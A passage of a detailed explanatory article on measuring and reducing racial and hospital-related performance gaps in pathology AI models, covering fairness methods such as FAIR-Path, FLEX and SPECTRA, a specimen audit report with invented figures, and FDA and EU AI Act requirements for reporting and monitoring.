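   L = Σᵢ (1 / |P(i)|) Σₚ −log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

   where p runs over P(i), |P(i)| is the number of patients in P(i), a runs over everyone in the batch except i, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the most similar patients dominate.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss, either before or together with ordinary training on the diagnosis.

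For example, a batch might contain a Black patient with lung adenocarcinoma, a White patient with adenocarcinoma and a Black patient with a squamous tumour. Suppose the first patient's features have a similarity of 0.5 to the second's and 0.6 to the third's. With τ = 0.1, the fraction in the brackets is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(6)) = 0.27, and the first patient contributes 1.31 to the loss. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2, that contribution falls to about 0.002. The two patients with adenocarcinoma then have similar features despite the difference in race, and the features of the two Black patients are no longer similar.

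The general contrastive loss does not use race, so if 90% of a batch is White, most of the pairs it pulls together are pairs of White patients. A method aimed at demographic gaps has to take group into account, for example by choosing pairs from different groups. Park's *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* instead adds a penalty when the features of face photographs contain sensitive information such as sex or ethnicity. Before FAIR-Path, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) had also used a supervised contrastive loss to reduce bias in X-ray models, in *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*.

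#### What the 88% means

Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities in the four audited models by around 88%. This could mean that the gaps became 88% smaller on average, or that 88% of the statistically significant gaps were no longer significant. The second would be a weaker result, because a gap can lose significance by shrinking only slightly. If the standard error is 4 points, for example, shrinking a gap from 8 points to 7 is enough.

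If the 88% refers to the number of gaps that closed, about 3.5% of tasks would still have a significant gap, down from 29%. That is less than the 5% expected by chance from one uncorrected test per task. Either the team corrected for multiple comparisons, or it followed up only the original gaps and did not count new ones that appeared after retraining. A replication should report both the gaps that closed and any new ones.

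Caruso does not report whether the reduction held at outside hospitals or how each group's accuracy changed. The nearest evidence on outside hospitals comes from *A Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Task Prediction and Fairness Inference* (Tsai, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a FAIR-Path co-author. The thesis presents a different framework, TrustMi, which also uses a contrastive loss designed to reduce reliance on demographic features. TrustMi first trains the features with this loss, then trains an aggregator for each task, including diagnosis, biomarker prediction and survival.

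TrustMi removed about 74% of the statistically significant disparities in the training datasets and 44% in external validation, while overall performance stayed about the same. If FAIR-Path loses effectiveness at a similar rate, its 88% reduction would be closer to 50% at a new hospital. That is a guess based on one related method, but it is a more sensible figure to plan with than 88%.

Yu's team is still working on ways to extend FAIR-Path to settings with few samples, where many of the gaps are. Another problem is that patient groups often attend different hospitals, so pulling together patients of different races also pulls together slides from different hospitals. Part of the benefit could therefore come from removing site signatures. This would still help patients, but an auditor who wants to know the cause can compare the gap within hospitals before and after the correction.

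### FLEX

Removing whatever differs between patient groups requires knowing each patient's group. Another approach is to specify what the model should keep. *Knowledge-Guided Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes FLEX, which uses descriptions and example images of each diagnosis to keep the information in an encoder's features that is relevant to the diagnosis and discard much of the rest.

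The text part consists of pathologist-approved phrases such as "invasive ductal carcinoma". A phrase contains no information about the scanner or stain, so features that match it well should depend less on the hospital. For the image part, an attention model selects typical tiles, the language model GPT-4o filters them, and pathologists verify the selection.

An earlier method from the same group shows how such a filter can work. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in Pathology Foundation Model*, divide the information that the filtered features keep from a tile into two parts:

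I(x; α) = I(α; c) + I(x; α | c)

Here x is the tile's original features, α its filtered features and c the set of text descriptions. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The first term on the right is the information the filtered features share with the descriptions. The second is all the other information that remains after filtering, such as stain colour or background.

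Training increases the first part with a contrastive loss, which pulls a tumour tile towards the description of its diagnosis and away from those of other diagnoses, fat, connective tissue and normal tissue. A slide's label doesn't apply to every tile, so this step uses only the tiles that best match the descriptions of the possible diagnoses.

To reduce the second part, the filter outputs an average and a spread for each feature and draws a random value from that range. A penalty grows as these ranges move away from a standard bell curve, so the filter keeps a detail only when it helps to match the descriptions. This step applies to every tile, because any tile can carry irrelevant detail. It works only alongside the descriptions. When Huang and colleagues left them out, the features also lost the information needed for diagnosis.

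The FLEX team trained their method on TCGA and tested it on 16 tasks covering tissue types, biomarkers and gene mutations. In site-preserved cross-validation, FLEX raised accuracy at unseen hospitals by 15.13% for classifying stomach cancers by Lauren type, a system based on how the tumour grows. Without further training, it also beat the baseline methods on two outside collections, CPTAC and one of the team's own.

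*FLEX* reports smaller gaps between racial groups, such as White and Black patients, across several tasks. Differences in sensitivity were also smaller than with standard methods for normalising stain colours. The project summary gives no sizes for these changes, so they can't be compared with FAIR-Path's 88% or with Vaidya's gaps.

FLEX is most attractive to a hospital that has both site signatures and a racial gap, since it targets both. But this makes the fairness result harder to interpret, because a smaller pooled gap could come entirely from smaller differences between hospitals. FLEX also needs an encoder trained on images and text together, such as CONCH or the two others it was tested with. Encoders trained only on images, such as UNI and Virchow, have no text features to match. If a cancer tends to look unusual in some patients, a filter built from text descriptions of its typical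 appearance may also discard the signs that identify it in them.

### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner effects

Several groups in 2026 went further and changed the encoder itself, so that the same tissue gets similar features whatever the stain or scanner. One such method, SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, is trained on PLISM, a public collection in which researchers stained adjacent sections of 46 tissue types with 13 versions of H&E and scanned each on seven machines. This gives 91 images of nearly the same tissue, aligned tile by tile.

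At each training step, SPECTRA takes tiles from 900 locations, each imaged with the same two combinations of stain and scanner. Given a tile from the first combination, the network has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 from the second. All 900 candidates share a stain and scanner, so the network can only tell them apart by their tissue. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the encoder, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps.

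Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, applied another fine-tuning method to ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 is the best possible score. The two methods reached similar scores on the encoders they share:

| Encoder | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
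| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores are slightly inflated because the team used the same index to choose the best version of each encoder. Filiot's method also worked on lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals that had supplied no fine-tuning data. Phikon-v2's features grouped tiles from these slides by hospital before fine-tuning, and by whether they contained tumour afterwards.

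Accuracy mostly improved as well. With Filiot and colleagues' method, the average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. SPECTRA raised average AUROC on CPTAC tasks by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the encoder. But on one set of TCGA tiles, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The encoders may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores or real biological information, and the experiment doesn't show which.

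In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small network that alters its features. Like Vaidya's team, Zhang uses adversarial training, but to remove signs of the hospital instead of race. Disease classification performance stayed the same or improved.

None of the three gives results by race, sex or age, so their effect on demographic gaps is unknown. The invented two-hospital example gives some idea of what to expect. Fine-tuning that halved the difference between hospitals would reduce the racial gap from 12 points to 6, but it would not reduce a gap caused by differences between patients at the same hospital.

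Fine-tuning with SPECTRA worsened average calibration for four of the seven encoders, including UNI2-h and Virchow2, so it could even widen a gap at a shared threshold. A hospital that adopts a fine-tuned encoder should therefore retrain the aggregator, set a new threshold and repeat the whole comparison of patient groups. Filiot and colleagues have released fine-tuned versions of only Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, but SPECTRA's training code is public and can be applied to other encoders.

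### When a gap closes because one group does worse

A correction can narrow a gap by helping the worse-off group, by harming the better-off group, or both:

reduction in the gap = rise in the worse-off group + fall in the better-off group

In this invented example, a correction reduces a sensitivity gap from 16 points to 6:

| | Group A, 400 cases | Group B, 100 cases | All 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
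| Found before | 360 (90%) | 74 (74%) | 434 (86.8%) |
| Found after | 352 (88%) | 82 (82%) | 434 (86.8%) |
| Change | −8 cases | +8 cases | 0 |

Sensitivity rose 8 points in group B and fell 2 points in group A, while overall sensitivity stayed the same. A statement that a method "preserved overall performance", like the one about TrustMi, therefore doesn't rule out harm to one group. After the correction, the model found eight more cancers in group B and missed eight more in group A. Some people would accept that exchange because the model had been missing a much larger share of group B's cancers. Others would not, particularly if another remedy could help group B without harming group A. Either way, the hospital should know it is making this choice.

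Some fairness standards are hard to meet without making decisions worse for one group. In the invented example of ranking gaps, no threshold gives group C both the 84% sensitivity and the 16% false positive rate of group A. Without a better model, the only way to equalise both rates is to make decisions worse for group A, for instance by changing some of its correct results at random. A training penalty on unequal error rates can also push a model towards worse decisions for the better-served group, even if nobody intends this.

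To check for this, the auditor should count the cases each group gained and lost, as in the comparison of two encoders. It also helps to set a limit in advance, such as rejecting any correction that lowers a group's performance by more than 2 points. Showing that a correction stays within the limit takes many patients. If group A has 400 true cases and the correction gains 8 and loses 8, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −2 to 2 points. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 point would take about 1,500 cases.

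The false positive rate needs the same check. A correction that raises group B's sensitivity just by labelling more of its patients positive has only lowered the group's threshold, which can be done more simply.

### When a correction fails at a new hospital

The best-known warning about bias corrections comes from chest X-rays. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues at MIT trained models on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. They tried two kinds of correction, which Trafton describes in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. One rewarded a model for improving on the group where it did worst, and the other forced the model to remove demographic information from its features.

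Removing demographic information and focusing on the worst group both worked fairly well on new patients from the same hospital, without significantly reducing overall performance. On data from five other hospitals, the corrected models' overall accuracy remained high, but some models had large gaps again. Removing demographic information worked slightly better there than focusing on the worst group.

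A correction can even create a gap. Suppose group B's scores are 0.5 too high at the first hospital because most of its patients' slides went through one scanner. The developer raises group B's threshold from 1 to 1.5, which gives both groups a sensitivity of 84%. At a second hospital, every slide goes through a single scanner and the groups' scores no longer differ, so a threshold of 1 would give both groups a sensitivity of 84%. Because group B's threshold is still 1.5, its sensitivity is 69%.

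The same problem may help explain why reweighting did so little in Vaidya's study. For breast and lung subtyping, the team trained on TCGA and tested on Mass General Brigham patients, so any correction had to work at a new hospital. The MIT team's corrections had succeeded before the team tested them at a new hospital.

Later evidence from pathology is a little more encouraging. TrustMi was less effective in external validation, but it still removed 44% of the significant disparities. Fine-tuned encoders have stayed robust at hospitals outside their training data, although nobody has shown that this carries over to demographic gaps. It is reasonable to expect that methods that remove the cause of a shift, such as the scanner's influence on the features, are more likely to work elsewhere than methods that compensate for its effect at one hospital, but this still needs testing.

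Haoran Zhang of the MIT team recommends that hospitals evaluate any outside model on their own data, and train on their own data when they have enough. If the model has been corrected, the hospital should also test the uncorrected version on the same local patients to see whether the correction narrows the gap there, leaves it unchanged or widens it. It should repeat the test after changing a scanner or staining protocol, because either change can affect the model's performance as a move to a new hospital would.

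A hospital with few patients from the smaller group can't measure the gap precisely, but it can compare the groups' average scores among patients with the same diagnosis, which takes fewer patients than comparing error rates. Suppose the groups' scores differ at the hospital where the developer set separate thresholds. If they don't differ at the local hospital, it should go back to a shared threshold. If the score comparison is also too uncertain, several hospitals can test the same model and combine their within-hospital gaps using Mantel–Haenszel weights.

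## Reporting the audit, and what regulators require

A hospital choosing a pathology model usually can't repeat the developer's audit, so it has to judge the model from a written report. A good report includes enough raw counts for the reader to recalculate every gap. It also shows which patients are missing from the audit and how large a gap the audit could have overlooked.

### A specimen report

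The figures in this specimen are invented. They describe an audit of a lung subtyping model, starting with how the auditor tested it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests a lung cancer subtype from one H&E slide; a pathologist confirms every result |
| Version | Software 2.1, with the encoder's name and the source of its pretraining slides |
| Test patients | 1,360 from three hospitals that supplied no training slides; one slide each |
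| True diagnosis | Pathologist's final diagnosis, supported by antibody staining |
| Missing labels | No recorded race for 80 patients (6%) |
| Rejected slides | The software rejected slides from 22 further adenocarcinoma patients, 12 White and 10 Black |
| Threshold | 0.46 for everyone; the developer chose it before the test, to find 90% of adenocarcinomas at the training hospitals |
| Main comparison | Sensitivity for adenocarcinoma in Black and White patients, named in advance |
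| Gaps the audit would probably miss | Under about 9 points between Black and White patients; under about 30 points between Asian and White patients |

The next table gives the results by race, with 95% intervals in brackets. A full report would have the same table for sex and for age bands.

| Group | Adenocarcinomas found | Sensitivity | Squamous tumours labelled adenocarcinoma | False positive rate |
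|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 550 of 600 | 92% (89–94) | 36 of 400 | 9% (7–12) |
| Black | 126 of 150 | 84% (77–89) | 9 of 100 | 9% (5–16) |
| Asian | 18 of 20 | 90% (70–97) | 1 of 10 | 10% (2–40) |
| Race not recorded | 45 of 50 | 90% (79–96) | 3 of 30 | 10% (3–26) |
| **All** | **739 of 820** | **90% (88–92)** | **49 of 540** | **9% (7–12)** |

The last table breaks down the main comparison by hospital.

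| Hospital | White patients | Black patients | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 of 300 (95%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 5 points |
| 2 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 5 points |
| 3 | 85 of 100 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 5 points |
| Pooled | 550 of 600 (92%) | 126 of 150 (84%) | 8 points (1 to 14) |
| Average within hospitals | | | 5 points (−1 to 11) |

The model missed 16% of adenocarcinomas in Black patients and 8% in White patients. About a third of that gap arises because Black patients more often went to hospitals 2 and 3, where the model did worse for everyone. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance, but the true gap within hospitals could also be as large as 11 points, so the auditor can't conclude that the model works equally well for both groups. The false positive rates are equal, which suggests that the model is worse at distinguishing adenocarcinomas from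 other cases in Black patients, a problem that a separate threshold for them wouldn't fix.

The missing labels matter less here, because the pooled gap stays between 3 and 11 points no matter how the 50 adenocarcinoma patients with no recorded race are divided between the groups. The rejected slides could matter more. If the model would have missed all 22 cancers whose slides were rejected, sensitivity would be 90% for White patients and 79% for Black patients, a gap of 11 points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this worst-case check because slides that software rejects as poor quality may actually be difficult cases.

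The result for Asian patients supports no conclusion. The model found 18 of 20 cancers, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 70 to 97%.

### Reporting standards

Many published studies leave out this kind of detail. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) scored 87 publications on ten reporting items and found an average of 4.6. Only seven described any monitoring of fairness after a model went into use. The review covers medical AI in general, and the 87 include reviews and methods papers, which can't be expected to report every item. It also examined five studies that defined their gaps clearly enough to compare, but the definitions differed too much to combine the results. If studies reported raw counts, readers could calculate the same measure for each one.

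Three standards cover results by patient group. TRIPOD+AI is for studies of prediction models, STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and STANDING Together is mainly about documenting who is in a dataset. A study of lung subtyping would normally follow STARD-AI, while the creators of a new slide collection would follow STANDING Together. None is legally required, but a journal can make one a condition of publication.

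### US rules

The FDA's most detailed advice on patient groups is in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025). The guidance is not binding and would not be even if finalized. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, it became a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a final version.

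The draft's recommendations for companies seeking authorisation match much of the specimen report:

- Plan the comparisons before the test. They should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment.
- Test on patients from hospitals that supplied no development data. Three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate.
- Explain how the threshold was chosen, and which data any pretrained model learned from. For most new pathology models, that means naming the foundation model's slide collection.
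- Account for patients who have several images when calculating intervals.
- If demographic data are missing, explain why, and how the company has controlled the resulting risk.

A company that claims a specific level of performance in one group needs enough patients to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each group. A company could follow this advice and still produce an audit like the specimen audit, which is too imprecise to show whether the gap within hospitals is zero or 11 points.

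Other US duties are binding. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and must run a quality system that manages risks from changes in performance. For certain device studies, the law also requires a plan for enrolling a diverse group of patients. Wang and Odabachian explain that a laboratory's digital pathology workflow must meet the standards for test validation and quality control under the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Alluhaibi notes that 45 CFR 92.210, a federal rule on discrimination through tools that support care decisions, may also apply, so a hospital should check whether it covers the model.

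### EU rules

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk AI, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move the start date for AI in medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, which include tests on tissue samples, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Industry groups had wanted these products to follow device law alone, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the final text keeps them under both the Act and EU device law, which already applies.

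Three articles of the Act matter most for an audit:

- *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, and take steps to correct them.
- Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate.
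- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the product's life, and the instructions must state it.

None of these articles sets a maximum gap or a minimum number of patients. Article 13 comes closest to requiring a table like the specimen's, but the words "where appropriate" make it debatable when one is required.

Some details could still change. One of the amending articles, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission can then limit the matching AI Act duties for products covered by that law.

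Products on the market before August 2028 are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. A model launched in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years, although replacing its encoder might well count as a significant change. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, but Article 4a of the amended Act already lets developers and hospitals use it to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't help if nobody recorded patients' ethnicity.

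### What authorised products disclose

A hospital can't tell from authorisation alone how well a model works for each patient group, and the authorisation may not cover the model at all. In 2017 the FDA authorised the Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution, the first whole-slide imaging system for primary diagnosis in the US. That decision allowed pathologists to diagnose from a screen instead of a microscope, but it provides no evidence about a subtyping model that analyses the same images.

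A buyer of an authorised AI product can start with the FDA's public summary. The 2025 draft includes a sample summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance. This format is only recommended, and it isn't clear how many authorised pathology products have published results by race, age and sex. Vaidya's team has called for regulators to include such results in their evaluations.

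A hospital buying a model should check whether the summary gives performance for each group or only the number of patients in it. The statement "12% of test patients were Black", for example, doesn't show how often the model was right for those patients. If the results are missing, the hospital can ask the vendor for the counts in the specimen tables and make them a condition of purchase.

### After the model goes into use

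The performance gap between patient groups can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose a model finds 95% of adenocarcinomas in surgical specimens and 80% in small biopsies, whatever the patient's race. If biopsies rise from 20% to 60% of one racial group's cases, sensitivity in that group falls from 92% to 86%. An auditor would see a new racial gap, but would need records of specimen type as well as race to find the cause.

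In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends watching for changes in patient demographics, disease frequency, image data and the way staff use the software. It generally doesn't require companies to submit a monitoring plan for a device cleared through the 510(k) route as substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device.

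Software updates need a separate check. Final FDA guidance from August 2025 allows a manufacturer to describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A hospital could therefore receive an updated model that the FDA has not reviewed separately. The hospital should keep a fixed set of local slides with confirmed diagnoses, run the old and new versions on them, and count how many cases in each patient group the new version newly gets right or wrong.

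A hospital's own monitoring could work like this:

1. Before launch, run the model on past local cases and fill in the specimen tables.
2. Each month, compare the average score, the share of slides rejected and the share labelled adenocarcinoma in each group with their earlier levels. None of these needs a confirmed diagnosis, so they can reveal a problem early. A change may also just reflect different patients.
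3. Each quarter, add the newly confirmed diagnoses and recalculate sensitivity and false positive rate by group.
4. After any change of scanner, stain or software, repeat the first step.

Eight quarterly tests at the usual 5% level have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. A Bonferroni correction for the number of planned tests guards against this.

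### When there are too few patients

Small vendors and hospitals can reasonably object that they will never have enough patients for such an audit. Detecting even a 10-point gap takes about 150 true cases in the smaller group. A hospital that sees 30 Black patients with lung adenocarcinoma a year would need five years to reach 150, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

The EU lets small companies write simpler technical documents and scale their quality system to their size, but it requires the same level of protection, so these concessions don't solve this problem.

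It is better for hospitals to pool their results. Five such hospitals could collect 150 cases in a year without sharing slides or patient records. Each could run the model locally and send four numbers for each diagnosis: the cases found and missed in each of the two groups. Those numbers are enough to calculate the average gap within hospitals, and sending only them avoids breaching Article 4a's ban on passing individual patients' ethnicity to anyone else. The hospitals would have to agree beforehand on the model version, the threshold and the race categories.

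Vendors can also gather evidence after launch. This is easier to defend when a pathologist reads every slide anyway, because the pathologist may catch the model's errors while the data are collected. It is much harder to defend when the model decides who gets a gene test. Patients it wrongly labels negative may never have the test, so their mutations won't appear in the data, and the model's sensitivity will look better than it is. A hospital can correct for this by testing a random sample of the patients the model labels negative, say one in ten, in every patient group.

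Hospitals that build their own models may eventually get separate rules. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues against both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.
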